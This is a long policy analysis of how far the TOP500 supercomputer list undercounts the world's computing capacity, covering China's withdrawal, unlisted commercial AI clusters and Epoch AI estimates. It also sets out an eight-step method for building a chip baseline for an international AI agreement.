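China's exascale machines OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are missing from the TOP500 because their operators never submitted a result. Some other clusters are missing because their chips have hardly any double-precision performance, but these two were each reportedly fast enough on LINPACK to take first place in 2021. Owners of smaller Chinese systems stopped submitting results, and the number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 228 in November 2019 to 18 in November 2026.

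### The number of Chinese entries

| Edition | Chinese systems |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | 219 |
| November 2019 | 228 |
| November 2021 | 173 |
| June 2022 | 173 |
| November 2022 | 162 |
| June 2023 | 134 |
| November 2023 | 104 |
| November 2024 | 63 |
| June 2025 | 47 |
| November 2025 | 40 |
| June 2026 | 30 |
| November 2026 | 18 |

Published counts of Chinese systems sometimes differ by one. For the peak in November 2019, Xinhua's *China extends lead in quantity of Top500 supercomputers* (2019) gives 228 and Scientific Computing World gives 227. For November 2024, IREG Observatory's *Supercomputer ranking from Top 500* gives 63 and Hsiao's *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* gives 62. The drops from 173 to 162 and from 134 to 104 come from TOP500's own announcements, *ORNL's Exaflop Machine Frontier Keeps Top Spot* (2022) and its counterpart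 a year later.

China's peak of 228 systems in November 2019 was less impressive than it looks. According to TOP500, the whole list reached 1.65 exaflop/s that month, and China had 32.3% of that, or about 0.53 exaflop/s. Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A supplied 0.154 exaflop/s of China's total. The other 226 Chinese systems therefore averaged about 1.7 petaflop/s, on a list where every system had at least 1 petaflop/s.

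Many of these small entries were also only parts of machines. ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2022 Our New Systems Analysis Top Shuffle but Little Change* (2022) explains that the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo ran LINPACK on parts of clusters it had sold to large internet companies, usually Chinese ones, to get more systems onto the list. A count of Chinese computing sites based on the 2019 edition would therefore include some sites several times. Lenovo did the same abroad. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) reports that 19 of the 44 new systems belonged to a single site, which counted towards the American total and whose owner was listed only as "Software Company".

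China's listed performance has risen even though its number of entries has fallen. LineShine alone reaches 2.198 exaflop/s, about four times the combined performance of all 228 Chinese systems listed in 2019. A reader who counted only entries would conclude that China had lost 92% of its large computers.

### When the withdrawal happened

Sources give at least five dates for China's withdrawal. Balci writes that China has submitted nothing new since 2016. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) puts the stop in 2017, and Tom's Hardware puts it around 2021. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that submissions had halted, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. Most of the disagreement disappears if one considers flagships, ordinary new systems and old entries separately.

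The last new flagship China submitted before the break was Sunway TaihuLight, which led the list from June 2016. DCD's *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* gives 2017 as the installation year of Tianhe-2A, but a version of that machine led the list from 2013 to 2015, so 2017 must be when it was upgraded. The two earliest dates are about right for flagships.

China was still submitting new machines to the TOP500 in large numbers in 2019. It was gaining places on the list that year, which it could not have done with its existing machines alone, because the list changed quickly. In 2018 more than a quarter of the entries were replaced with every edition.

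These ordinary submissions had stopped by June 2022, when ServeTheHome found no new Chinese systems. China's total was the same as in November 2021, so none of the 39 machines that left the list can have been Chinese. It seems odd that a country with a third of the entries lost none, though the American count fell by 24 in the same six months, which accounts for most of the departures.

TechSpot reports that China added one system, which it does not name, in the first half of 2023, but ServeTheHome describes China as no longer submitting domestic systems at that point. If TechSpot is right, Reuters has the correct date for the last entry. According to IREG Observatory, none of the 63 Chinese systems on the November 2024 list was new.

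Almost everything after that is the slow disappearance of old entries. China went from 162 systems in November 2022 to 18 four years later, which means that the number halved about every fifteen months. Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算* looks at the 28 systems that, by its count, left the list in November 2026. They had been on it for an average of 5.4 years, 24 of them had no accelerators, and most used Intel processors released between 2017 and 2019. Lenovo had made 17 of them, and 14 were in China. (Its figures are off by one somewhere. China had 30 systems in June, lost 14 and gained one, which makes 17 and not 18.)

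Hsiao points out that the steep fall after June 2023 coincides with the American decision to blacklist Inspur, a large Chinese supercomputer maker, that March. The blacklisting may have discouraged some owners, but it can't have started the fall, because new submissions had already stopped. Without them, the old clusters would have dropped off the list anyway as the threshold rose.

The TOP500 editions up to November 2021 are therefore the best ones for checking a Chinese declaration. The processors they list are old, and many owners are anonymous, but the named sites are still useful. TaihuLight is at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi and Tianhe-2A is at the one in Guangzhou. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are reportedly at the same two centres. An inspector who knew of neither new machine could have found both by asking the owners of the older two what they had bought since.

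### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, built by China's National University of Defense Technology, have never been on the TOP500. Tom's Hardware reports that both appeared in scientific papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize. Entrants must describe a large calculation they have run, so the papers are good evidence that the machines exist and work. Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* quotes Jack Dongarra, who helps to compile the list, as saying "We know they exist".

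Their speeds are much less certain. The usual figures come from The Next Platform's *Testing The Mettle Of The Top Supercomputing Iron On Earth*.

| Machine | Reported site | Peak (exaflop/s) | LINPACK (exaflop/s) | How firm the speeds are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | Wuxi | 1.3 | 1.05, in March 2021 | One specific report of a test, never submitted |
| Tianhe-3 | Guangzhou | 1.3 | "over 1" | Hearsay in round numbers |
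| Sugon machine | Not given | Not given | Not given | Only a report that a prototype was finished |

OceanLight's two figures imply that it reached 81% of its peak, which is plausible given LineShine's 80% and JUPITER Booster's 82%. But a well-informed person inventing a LINPACK score would also choose a plausible one, and there is no published matrix size or run time to check it against. Dongarra said in 2022 that he had not received a benchmark run from either OceanLight or Tianhe-3, and that their performance "remains a mystery".

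The Next Platform is more cautious about Tianhe-3, writing that it is "said to have" its capacity. It would be a coincidence if two machines with different Chinese processors had exactly the same peak, so someone may have reused OceanLight's number. A baseline could reasonably record Tianhe-3 as a machine of about 1 exaflop/s whose size nobody outside China has confirmed.

The third machine in the table is the least documented. South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* mentions a finished exascale prototype from Sugon, a manufacturer backed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, along with the other two machines. CNIS, the exascale machine with 45,056 accelerators described earlier, is better documented than all three because its users published the number of nodes and the speed of each accelerator. A careful search of scientific papers can evidently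 find details that an inspector would want, even about machines that have never been ranked.

The missing systems have distorted the list's history. If OceanLight did reach 1.05 exaflop/s in March 2021, it was more than twice as fast as Fugaku, which held first place with 0.442 exaflop/s, and it passed 1 exaflop/s a year before Frontier, the first listed machine to do so. It would still rank fourth today, just ahead of Aurora. TOP500 counts LineShine as the fifth exascale system overall, but its count includes only submitted systems.

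### China's own list

The Chinese Society of Computer Science publishes a domestic ranking, the HPC TOP100, but it lists no exascale system either.

According to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*, 72% of the systems in the 2023 edition of China's domestic list were anonymous. Of the 50 fastest machines, 21 entered service between 2021 and 2023, so Chinese owners kept building large systems while they largely stopped submitting them to the TOP500. Most of the machines on the domestic list used American technology.

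The list leaves out the exascale machines, but its fastest system, also anonymous, is still a large computer that the TOP500 lacks. insideHPC reports its speed as 620 petaflop/s. The system would rank sixth on the current TOP500 if that is a LINPACK result, or eighth if it is a theoretical peak and the machine reaches 80% of it. Either way, it is at least five times as fast as TaihuLight, which was the fastest Chinese machine on the TOP500 until LineShine was added.

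The domestic list then stopped showing new systems as well. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* found none in that edition, only a change in total performance that suggested small upgrades. China had just installed 21 of its top 50 machines in three years, so it is hard to believe that it added none in the next. Tom's Hardware suspects that owners deliberately withheld information.

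An inspector could use the HPC TOP100 to show that a declaration lists too few machines. If the government declared fewer large machines than its own computer society had ranked, it would have to explain the difference. But most of the owners' names are missing from the ranking, so the inspector could not tell which machines had been left out.

### Why owners stopped submitting

Most accounts attribute the missing entries to fear of American sanctions. In 2022 a scientist involved in the submissions told the South China Morning Post that China had "halted indefinitely" its reporting to the TOP500 because of trade frictions with the United States. He asked not to be named because he had no permission to talk to the press. By then the United States had put at least 12 Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing, including Sugon and the Wuxi centre, on an export blacklist, and American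 firms need a licence to sell to them.

The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, gave the same reason that week, writing that Chinese companies that do well on the list "may be blacklisted by the US and encounter harsher sanctions". This is probably the closest thing to an official explanation that anyone has published, since the science ministry didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

Dongarra gives a similar account. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese colleagues have told him that they had no permission to submit results, and he attributes the omissions to a wish to avoid American attention, not to slow machines. Outsiders can't check either account, because Dongarra is repeating private conversations and the scientist in the newspaper is anonymous. But the two accounts agree, and Dongarra is well placed to hear from Chinese colleagues because submitters send him their results.

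Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear whether the government had ordered a withdrawal, since some universities were still sending in data. She also thought that withdrawing would hurt Chinese supercomputer companies by reducing the pressure to compete.

The fear of sanctions also doesn't fully explain why OceanLight is missing, because the centre in Wuxi that hosts it was already on the blacklist. But publishing a score might have drawn attention to the companies that designed and made the processors, which would be a good reason not to publish if any of them still depended on foreign tools or factories.

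TechSpot mentions another possible explanation, a belief that China was getting around sanctions to build its supercomputers. An owner using smuggled chips would have a reason not to publish the model number. The Next Platform's analysis of the 2022 lists suggested that China might be waiting for El Capitan, a forthcoming American machine. If China wants first place, it has little reason to announce a record that El Capitan would soon break.

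The small commercial clusters may be missing simply because vendors lost interest in listing them. Eastmoney counts 258 industrial systems on the list in November 2021 and 146 five years later, and only two of November's 28 newcomers were industrial. China's total fell by 90% over the same period, so vendors' loss of interest can't fully explain the decline, but many of the lost Chinese entries were industrial too. An agreement's drafters shouldn't assume that a political decision explains every missing web-hosting cluster.

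### The return in 2026

LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted the result and wanted recognition for it, but not surprised by the speed.

Two reported facts about LineShine would make it safer to disclose than its predecessors. The first is that all its parts are Chinese, so the United States can't stop the supply. This is plausible but unproven, because the operators don't name the designer of the LX2 processor and nobody has documented which factory makes it. Jon Peddie Research attributes the design to Huawei. Tom's Hardware considers the Chinese chipmaker SMIC the obvious manufacturer, but only because sanctions rule out the alternatives.

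The other explanation is that LineShine was built without public money, which Tom's Hardware argues lowers the political risk of publishing. This is harder to accept, because the machine stands in a national supercomputing centre and was developed at a public university. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits the development to a team under Lu Yutong, one of its professors. Private investors may have paid for the hardware, but the state was clearly involved.

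The second return was much smaller. In November, China Telecom's cloud business entered CTyun HPC – shanghai15, the only new Chinese system in that edition, according to Eastmoney. It has Hygon processors and MetaX C588 accelerators, both Chinese, and runs China Telecom's own operating system. No system with Hygon processors had entered the list since November 2018. The number in the system's name might mean that China Telecom has other clusters like it.

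CTyun is modest in size, but it matters to an AI agreement because it is a commercial cloud with Chinese accelerators. It now gives inspectors one public example of what Chinese companies are using in place of Nvidia's chips.

But these two machines do not amount to a general return, since the organisers' summary of the November list states that "No other big system from China was reported". OceanLight, Tianhe-3, CNIS and the anonymous leader of the HPC TOP100 are all still missing.

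### Two readings of the return

One interpretation is that owners disclose a machine when it is in their interest. LineShine gave Shenzhen first place in the world and China a chance to argue that export controls had failed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China was hoping to convince the world of this. China Telecom sells cloud computing and MetaX sells accelerators, so CTyun's entry is cheap advertising for both. OceanLight's 2021 result would now rank fourth, so its operators would gain very little from submitting it.

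Alternatively, owners may report again once sanctions can no longer hurt them. Consistent with this, both newcomers use Chinese processors, while the owners of clusters built with American technology have stayed away. But TechSpot describes OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which are still absent, as using Chinese chip designs too. Their processors might depend on foreign manufacturing in a way that LineShine's don't. If not, sanctions are a poor explanation for their absence.

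So far the first interpretation fits slightly better, mainly because of those two machines. There have been only two editions since China's return, however, and the operators of an old supercomputer may not want to give up several hours of scientific work for a benchmark. Further submissions would help to decide:

| What happens next | Reading it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OceanLight or Tianhe-3 is submitted | Sanctions | Neither would earn much prestige now |
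| Several centres submit middling machines with Chinese chips | Sanctions | Owners no longer need a record to make publishing worthwhile |
| Only record-breakers and the first users of a new chip appear | Owner's interest | Everyone else has nothing to advertise |
| An owner submits a fast cluster of restricted American chips | Owner's interest | The owner accepts the risk of sanctions to get the recognition |
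| Submissions stop after Washington blacklists MetaX or the maker of the LX2 | Sanctions | Owners are still reacting to the threat |

If owners publish what flatters them, an agreement that capped chips would give them a new reason not to report machines, since each one they reported would use up part of their country's allowance. The parties would then have to rely on compulsory declarations and inspections.

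If sanctions are the main obstacle, the parties could promise not to use declarations to choose targets for export controls, and have the inspecting agency keep the details confidential, as the IAEA does. China would have reason to doubt such a promise, because an American official who learned which factory made a processor would find it hard to ignore that when choosing targets. An international inspectorate could reduce this risk by checking the delivery records itself and giving other governments only the result.

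The name of the company that makes LineShine's processor would need this kind of protection. Inspectors would want the name so they could check whether any of the processors went to a second machine, but the United States could use it to impose sanctions.

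## Which commercial AI clusters are missing

Most American companies' AI clusters are also missing from the TOP500, although these companies have no reason to fear American sanctions. The clearest case is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis. Pilz and colleagues count 200,000 Nvidia chips there in March 2025. At Eagle's 39 teraflop/s per chip, Colossus would reach 7.8 exaflop/s on LINPACK, about three and a half times LineShine's score. A cluster that size would probably be less efficient than Eagle, but Colossus would still rank first at a third of that speed.

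### Why companies seldom submit

LINPACK needs the whole machine to itself. Lockwood (2025) reports in *SC'25 recap* that JUPITER Booster's 1-exaflop/s run took two hours and seven minutes and apparently used all 5,884 nodes. He notes that a large machine in daily use usually has at least one failed node. The network also has to be excellent. The blog post *Colossus versus El Capitan* explains that the matrices shrink during the run, so towards the end the processors spend much of their time waiting for messages from each other. Operators may need several attempts, and a cloud company would have to move its customers' jobs elsewhere each time.

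The machine time costs less than one might expect. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion. If xAI spreads that over four years, an hour of the whole machine costs about $200,000, and a run as long as JUPITER's would cost a little over $400,000. At the earlier price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, also spread over four years, Eagle's 33-minute run would have cost around $7,000. Preparation could cost far more. A week of tuning on all of Colossus would use $34 million of machine time, though engineers would do most of that work on a small part of the cluster first.

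A company could afford to run LINPACK, but most would get very little in return. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls the benchmark a distraction for privately held clusters. A customer who wants to train a language model learns little from a double-precision score. Much of the hardware doesn't serve outside customers. Epoch AI divides the hyperscalers' use of AI chips into renting them out, running their own AI laboratories, and powering products such as search and advertising. Meta has no cloud division, so it has no computing customers to impress. Google and Amazon also own large numbers of chips that can't run LINPACK in double precision.

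Secrecy is another possible motive, because anyone can work out the number of chips from a TOP500 entry. The direct evidence is thin. In rbanffy's discussion thread *AMD now has more compute on the top 500 than Nvidia*, an anonymous commenter who claims to have worked on AI infrastructure writes that some companies want to hide the size of their clusters. But companies also boast about size when it suits them. In January 2024 Meta announced that it would buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year. An announcement like that impresses investors but reveals less to competitors than a LINPACK entry would, because it doesn't show how many chips are at each site or whether they work well together.

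The list's organisers could try to make it more attractive to these companies. Lockwood reports that Dongarra, Simon and Strohmaier are handing control of the list to a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, but will stay on the steering committee. He hopes this will lead to new ways of ranking machines. A benchmark closer to AI training might bring in a few more cloud companies, but it would not bring in owners who prefer not to publish.

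### What the exceptions cover

Some companies do submit. Balci names Nvidia, Microsoft Azure, Nebius, Core42, Yotta, SoftBank, NTT, Telus and DeepL among those with AI machines on the list. Microsoft is the only hyperscaler he names. Most of the others are telecoms companies or smaller clouds, which probably have more to gain from the publicity.

| Owner | Entry | Chips in the entry | How much of the fleet |
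|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Eagle | 14,400 H100s | A tiny part |
| SoftBank | CHIE-4 | 4,088 B200s | One cluster, perhaps of several |
| Nvidia | Eos | 3,328 H100s | Part of one machine |
| Eni | HPC6 and HPC7 | 13,320 MI250Xs and 13,736 MI300As | Probably most of it |

Microsoft's entry, Eagle, is the most misleading if read as the company's whole fleet. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Eagle's 14,400 equal about 3% of that year's purchases. Omdia's estimate may also be low. The 72,000 H100s a month that Mark Russinovich mentioned would total 864,000 a year, although he may have been describing an unusually busy period. An inspector would need Nvidia's delivery records to resolve the discrepancy.

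SoftBank's CHIE-4 was the largest new machine on the November 2025 list. Its name suggests that it belongs to a series, but the entry doesn't show what else SoftBank owns, so an inspector would have to ask the company.

Nvidia's Eos joined the list in November 2023 with 485,888 cores. Each node has eight H100s and two 56-core processors, which the list counts as 1,168 cores, so the entry covers exactly 416 nodes and 3,328 H100s. Nvidia put the size of Eos at 10,752 H100s when it published MLPerf results that month, and at 4,608 a few months later. The entry leaves out more than a quarter of the machine by the smaller figure and more than two thirds by the larger one.

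Eni is different because it uses its computers to find and manage oil and gas, and does not sell computing time. Its work includes large physical simulations, so a double-precision score is useful to it. When HPC7 joined the list in June, Eni kept HPC6 on it. Other industrial companies have also submitted machines. Balci mentions Harpia, owned by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which reached 56.6 petaflop/s. The TOP500's coverage seems much better for companies that run simulations than for companies that sell AI, though a few examples can't show how complete even the industrial coverage is.

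### How Epoch AI counts the missing machines

To build Epoch AI's dataset, Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches, went through existing lists, and searched by hand for each machine's chips, owner, location and start date. Their main sources were company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs, and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. They found 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones. Each supercomputer had to be on a single campus, so a company's whole fleet could not count as one machine.

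The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. This range comes from comparing the dataset's total with estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers had produced and sold. The dataset has about 10% of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024, and about 15% of the chips the largest companies held at the start of 2025. It includes about half of the machines used for the 25 largest known training runs. Coverage also varies widely between companies, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's.

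In this dataset, companies' share of computing performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Machines with mixed ownership or funding make up the rest. The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading public machines by a factor of 1.9.

The public share of world capacity is probably well below 15%, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. If the dataset included every public machine but only 15% of world capacity, the public share would be 15% of that 15%, or a little over 2%. If coverage was equally poor in both sectors, the share would be the full 15%. The true share must be between these figures, and the lower part of the range seems more likely.

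Epoch AI has since tried a method that doesn't require finding the machines. Its researchers estimate how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold and divide them among the buyers. For Nvidia, they use the company's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own spending figures. They assign all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, and Chinese owners held just over 5%. The world total reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026.

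That total is consistent with the older dataset. In March 2025, Pilz and colleagues found machines totalling about a million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the European Union. If their dataset covered 10–20% of capacity, the true total would have been 5–10 million. Reaching 20 million would then have required two- to fourfold growth in 14 months. This is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024.

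The two methods disagree more about China. China has about 15% of the performance in the older dataset, three times its share in the ownership data. Some of the difference arises because the 15% is based on 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI now converts chips by their 8-bit speed where they have one, which gives older chips less weight. In H100-equivalents, the Chinese machines in the older dataset make up about 11% of the total for the three regions. The ownership estimates also leave out smuggled chips, so China's true share is higher than 5%, perhaps much higher.

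These estimates cover ownership, not use. If OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI counts them as Microsoft's. Some chips have several owners, such as a technology company and the investors who paid for its data centre. A party that wanted each chip declared only once would have to decide which owner should report it.

### How large the gap is

One way to measure the gap is to compare single sites. The table uses 16-bit speeds, as before.

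| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | TOP500 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus (March 2025) | xAI | 200,000 | Not listed |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory | 54,100 | 4 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 44,600 | 2 |
| Eagle | Microsoft | 14,400 | 7 |
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | 11,100 | 1 |

Colossus had 18 times LineShine's AI capacity and needed about 300 megawatts, compared with LineShine's 42. The figure for Colossus is 20 months old, and Pilz and colleagues found that the capacity of the leading AI machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that growth continued, the largest site in November 2026 would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents, twenty times as many as El Capitan. This extrapolation may be too high, because shortages of electricity or chips could have slowed the growth.

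The 500 machines on the list reached a combined 19.57 exaflop/s in November. At Eagle's 39 teraflop/s per H100, matching that would take about 500,000 H100s, or 2.5% of the total stock of 20 million.

The conversion treats all LINPACK performance as if it came from H100s, so it overstates the AI capacity of machines with older AI chips or none, and understates that of machines with newer ones. LineShine counts as 56,000 H100s, five times its real AI capacity. CHIE-4 has the capacity of 9,300 H100s but counts as about 3,500. The top ten machines, which supply half of the list's performance, together count as about 253,000 H100s, about 30% more than the 194,000 H100-equivalents their chips add up to. The error for the other half is harder to judge, because that half includes both old clusters without accelerators and new ones with B200s.

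The stock estimate is also six months older than the list, so the list's share of the November stock must be smaller. But Epoch AI counts chips when manufacturers record the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on, so some of those chips were not yet in working clusters. Allowing for all this, the list probably covers between 1% and 4% of the world's AI capacity.

A cruder comparison does not rely on the estimate of the world's stock. According to Omdia, the five hyperscalers bought about 1.2 million Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice the number of H100s needed to match the entire TOP500.

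### Could the parties ignore the gap?

The missing commercial clusters might not matter if the TOP500 only has to supply the scientific part of a baseline. Companies would declare clusters such as Colossus under the agreement's main rules, so the list would not need to include them.

This works as long as inspectors can tell the two kinds of machine apart. That was fairly easy when a government laboratory bought a supercomputer, put it in its own building and gave scientists time on it. Lux, the new machine at No. 14, is harder to classify. Roach describes it as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the U.S. Department of Energy. According to the Oak Ridge announcement that Lockwood quotes, Lux uses Oracle's cloud, though Lockwood remarks that it isn't clear what this means. If Oracle owns some of the chips or can rent them to others, Lux is partly a commercial cluster,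 although it has a national laboratory's name on it.

Larger projects of this kind are planned. Argonne has announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 GPUs that involves Oracle and Nvidia. The announcement refers to "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". The Department of Energy has also looked into letting companies build AI data centres on its land, including a site at Argonne that could supply up to 1 gigawatt and one at Oak Ridge with up to 800 megawatts. Lockwood guesses that cloud companies will run commercial services next to the laboratories and give them some of the capacity in return, though he stresses that he is speculating. If he is right, one campus could have scientific and commercial chips in adjoining halls, or the same chips could do both kinds of work on different days.

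Europe may go the same way. EuroHPC, the public body that buys supercomputers for the European Union and its partners, wants "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI processors each, and its head of infrastructure has spoken of the need for public-private partnerships to build them.

Scientists can also rent ordinary cloud capacity. Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies may have access to company machines this way. If a university rents 2,000 H100s from Microsoft for a year to run a climate model, the chips are used for science but owned by a company, and they won't appear on the TOP500 under the university's name. An agreement that protected only machines owned by public institutions would leave this work unprotected. Applying one that protected any scientific use would require knowing what was running on the cloud, which companies normally keep confidential.

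Public machines also do commercially useful AI work. In 2022 a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Training took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, so it would have needed approval and monitoring under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Exempting Jean Zay as a scientific machine could have let the run go ahead without either.

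Mislabelling is especially dangerous because commercial AI clusters have far more total computing power than scientific machines. If owners passed off 5% of the world's AI chips as scientific, that would add a million H100-equivalents to the exempt category, about twice the total in the TOP500. To detect this, the parties need to count commercial machines as well as scientific ones, so that every chip a manufacturer delivered appears in one category or the other.

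The gap is therefore harmless only if the parties have another way to count commercial chips. Requiring owners to declare scientific chips before claiming an exemption, as states do with nuclear material, would also be safer. The TOP500 could still help identify long-established simulation machines, whose status few people would dispute.

### Why so few new systems appeared in 2026

The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, down from 45 a year earlier and the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. If laboratories are just building fewer machines, the list may still be fairly complete for science, but if they have stopped submitting them, it is becoming less complete.

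Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, blames AI data centres for taking the new hardware. Lockwood made this argument in more detail a year earlier. Nvidia had been shipping its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in large numbers for most of a year, but they were only starting to appear on the list. Strohmaier suggested that scientific buyers were uneasy about them. Lockwood instead thinks that laboratories had to wait until the hyperscalers had received their orders, and that Blackwell suits most scientific programs well because they depend more on memory speed than on FP64 speed. The only Blackwell machines he found on the list used servers with eight GPUs, while the hyperscalers were filling their data centres with 72-GPU racks.

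The Next Platform attributed the weak November 2025 list to laboratories' funding and replacement cycles. This is plausible for the largest systems, since a laboratory that buys one about every five years will submit nothing for most editions. It explains a record low less well, because 32 years of these cycles had not produced one.

The Russian publisher Открытые системы (2026) reports in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* that the TOP500's organisers have commented on a shift towards AI "factories" and towards systems that serve many tasks and users instead of setting records. A laboratory that spends its budget on such capacity, or rents it, may never have a new machine of its own to submit.

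China's withdrawal explains much of the long decline in new entries, since Chinese owners once supplied so many of them. But it can't explain the drop from 45 to 27, because Chinese owners had already stopped submitting by 2025. The hyperscalers' absence can't directly explain the drop either, because they never submitted many systems. They could still have caused it indirectly, by outbidding laboratories for chips or by renting them capacity that the laboratories would otherwise have bought.

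Competition for hardware and money seems to be the best explanation for the latest fall, with funding cycles adding to it. This remains unproven, and Strohmaier said in November 2025, when growth had already slowed, that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason". Purchase records would test the explanation by showing whether laboratories are still waiting for machines they ordered, in which case Shilov and Lockwood are right, or received them and didn't submit them, which would mean the owners have lost interest in the list.

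Either way, the hardware on the list is getting older. When 190 systems changed in each edition, replacing the equivalent of the whole list took about 16 months. At 27 per edition, it would take more than nine years. A checker who relied on the TOP500 would mostly see machines bought years ago and would miss the chips most relevant to an AI agreement, which went into systems that aren't listed.

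## How to build a baseline from the list and other records

Even an ageing and incomplete list saves a checker some work, because it names 500 machines and describes their hardware. Turning it into a baseline takes eight steps, and their order matters because a machine left out at the first step will be missing from every later total.

The parties should have to do this only once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins.

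### The eight steps

1. Fix a reference date and merge recent editions. Every figure should describe the same day, because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the capacity added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at the same rate, it rises by about 8% a month. Merging editions from the past five or six years recovers most machines that became too slow for the list, and going back further mainly adds scrap. The data file gives each machine an identification number, which is safer than the name for matching entries. A checker who used only the detailed June 2026 file would miss newcomers such as South Korea's HanGang, which entered at No. 12 in November.

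2. Remove retired machines and duplicates. If it isn't clear whether a machine is still running, keep it until the owner answers. The dangerous mistake here is to delete the chips along with the machine, because the accelerators from a dismantled supercomputer may be running somewhere else. The second phase of a machine should stay, since its chips are additional. A second measurement of the same hardware should go.

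3. Convert cores to chips, by dividing as described earlier. In June, TOP500 counted 276 systems with accelerators. Of these, 201 used AMD's Instinct series or Nvidia's Hopper or Ampere chips (Ampere is the A100's generation), so a short table of core counts covers most of the work. The likely errors are a wrong guess about what a node contains and a LINPACK run that used only part of the machine. The second error always makes the count too low.

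4. Sort the machines by use. The list's own segments, such as research, academic, industry and government, are only a starting point. Meuer and colleagues put Italy's Leonardo under "Academic" and Finland's LUMI under "Research", although both are public machines in the EuroHPC network. Microsoft's Eagle is under "Industry", while Nebius, which also rents out AI chips, is under "Others". The segments mostly describe the owner, so a checker who treats them as a record of use will misclassify machines.

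5. Add machines that aren't listed. Procurement notices, grant records, national lists and scientific papers all name some. The checker has to decide how much evidence is enough, and it helps to record the source of each addition and how reliable it is. The likely error is double counting, because a machine may have one name in the tender, another in the press release and a third in the papers of the scientists who use it.

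6. Compare the totals with estimates of chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A checker can easily go wrong here by comparing sales up to one date with chips installed by another.

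7. Require a signed declaration from each owner, and investigate every mismatch. The form should ask for the exact chip model, the number installed, the number in storage, the street address, the operator, and any chips bought or disposed of in recent years. The owner should sign it before seeing the checker's estimate, or they could just copy the estimate. At this stage the main danger is accepting a plausible explanation without proof. "Those are spares" is often true, but the inspectors should see the spares.

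8. Inspect a sample. Visiting the largest sites covers the most chips per trip, but if inspectors visit only those, the owners of small sites will know that nobody is coming. A mixture is better, with every large site and a random selection of the others. Sampling tests only the sites that somebody has declared or found, so the inspectors also need a right to visit other places.

### Italy as an example

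Suppose the reference date is 31 December 2026. Italy's three largest machines on the TOP500 are Eni's HPC7 and HPC6, and Leonardo at the CINECA computing centre.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Supercomputers* counts 18 Italian entries in both November 2025 and June 2026. HPC7 and a smaller machine called Peano were new in June, so two others must have left the list, and merging the two editions gives at least 20 machines. The checker should search by country as well as by owner. TOP500's *CINECA* omits Leonardo, by far the centre's largest machine, because the list files it under a separate site called "EuroHPC/CINECA".

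CINECA's Marconi-100 shows why the second step needs care. It reached 21.64 petaflop/s, which would still place it just outside the top 100. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Top500 ranking*, which covers November 2025, lists Pitagora, at 27.9 petaflop/s, and Pitagora's CPU section, at 15.3, as the next two CINECA systems after Eni's HPC5. Marconi-100 would have come between them, so someone must have removed it from the list. Its chips could be in a warehouse, in another machine or in a recycling plant.

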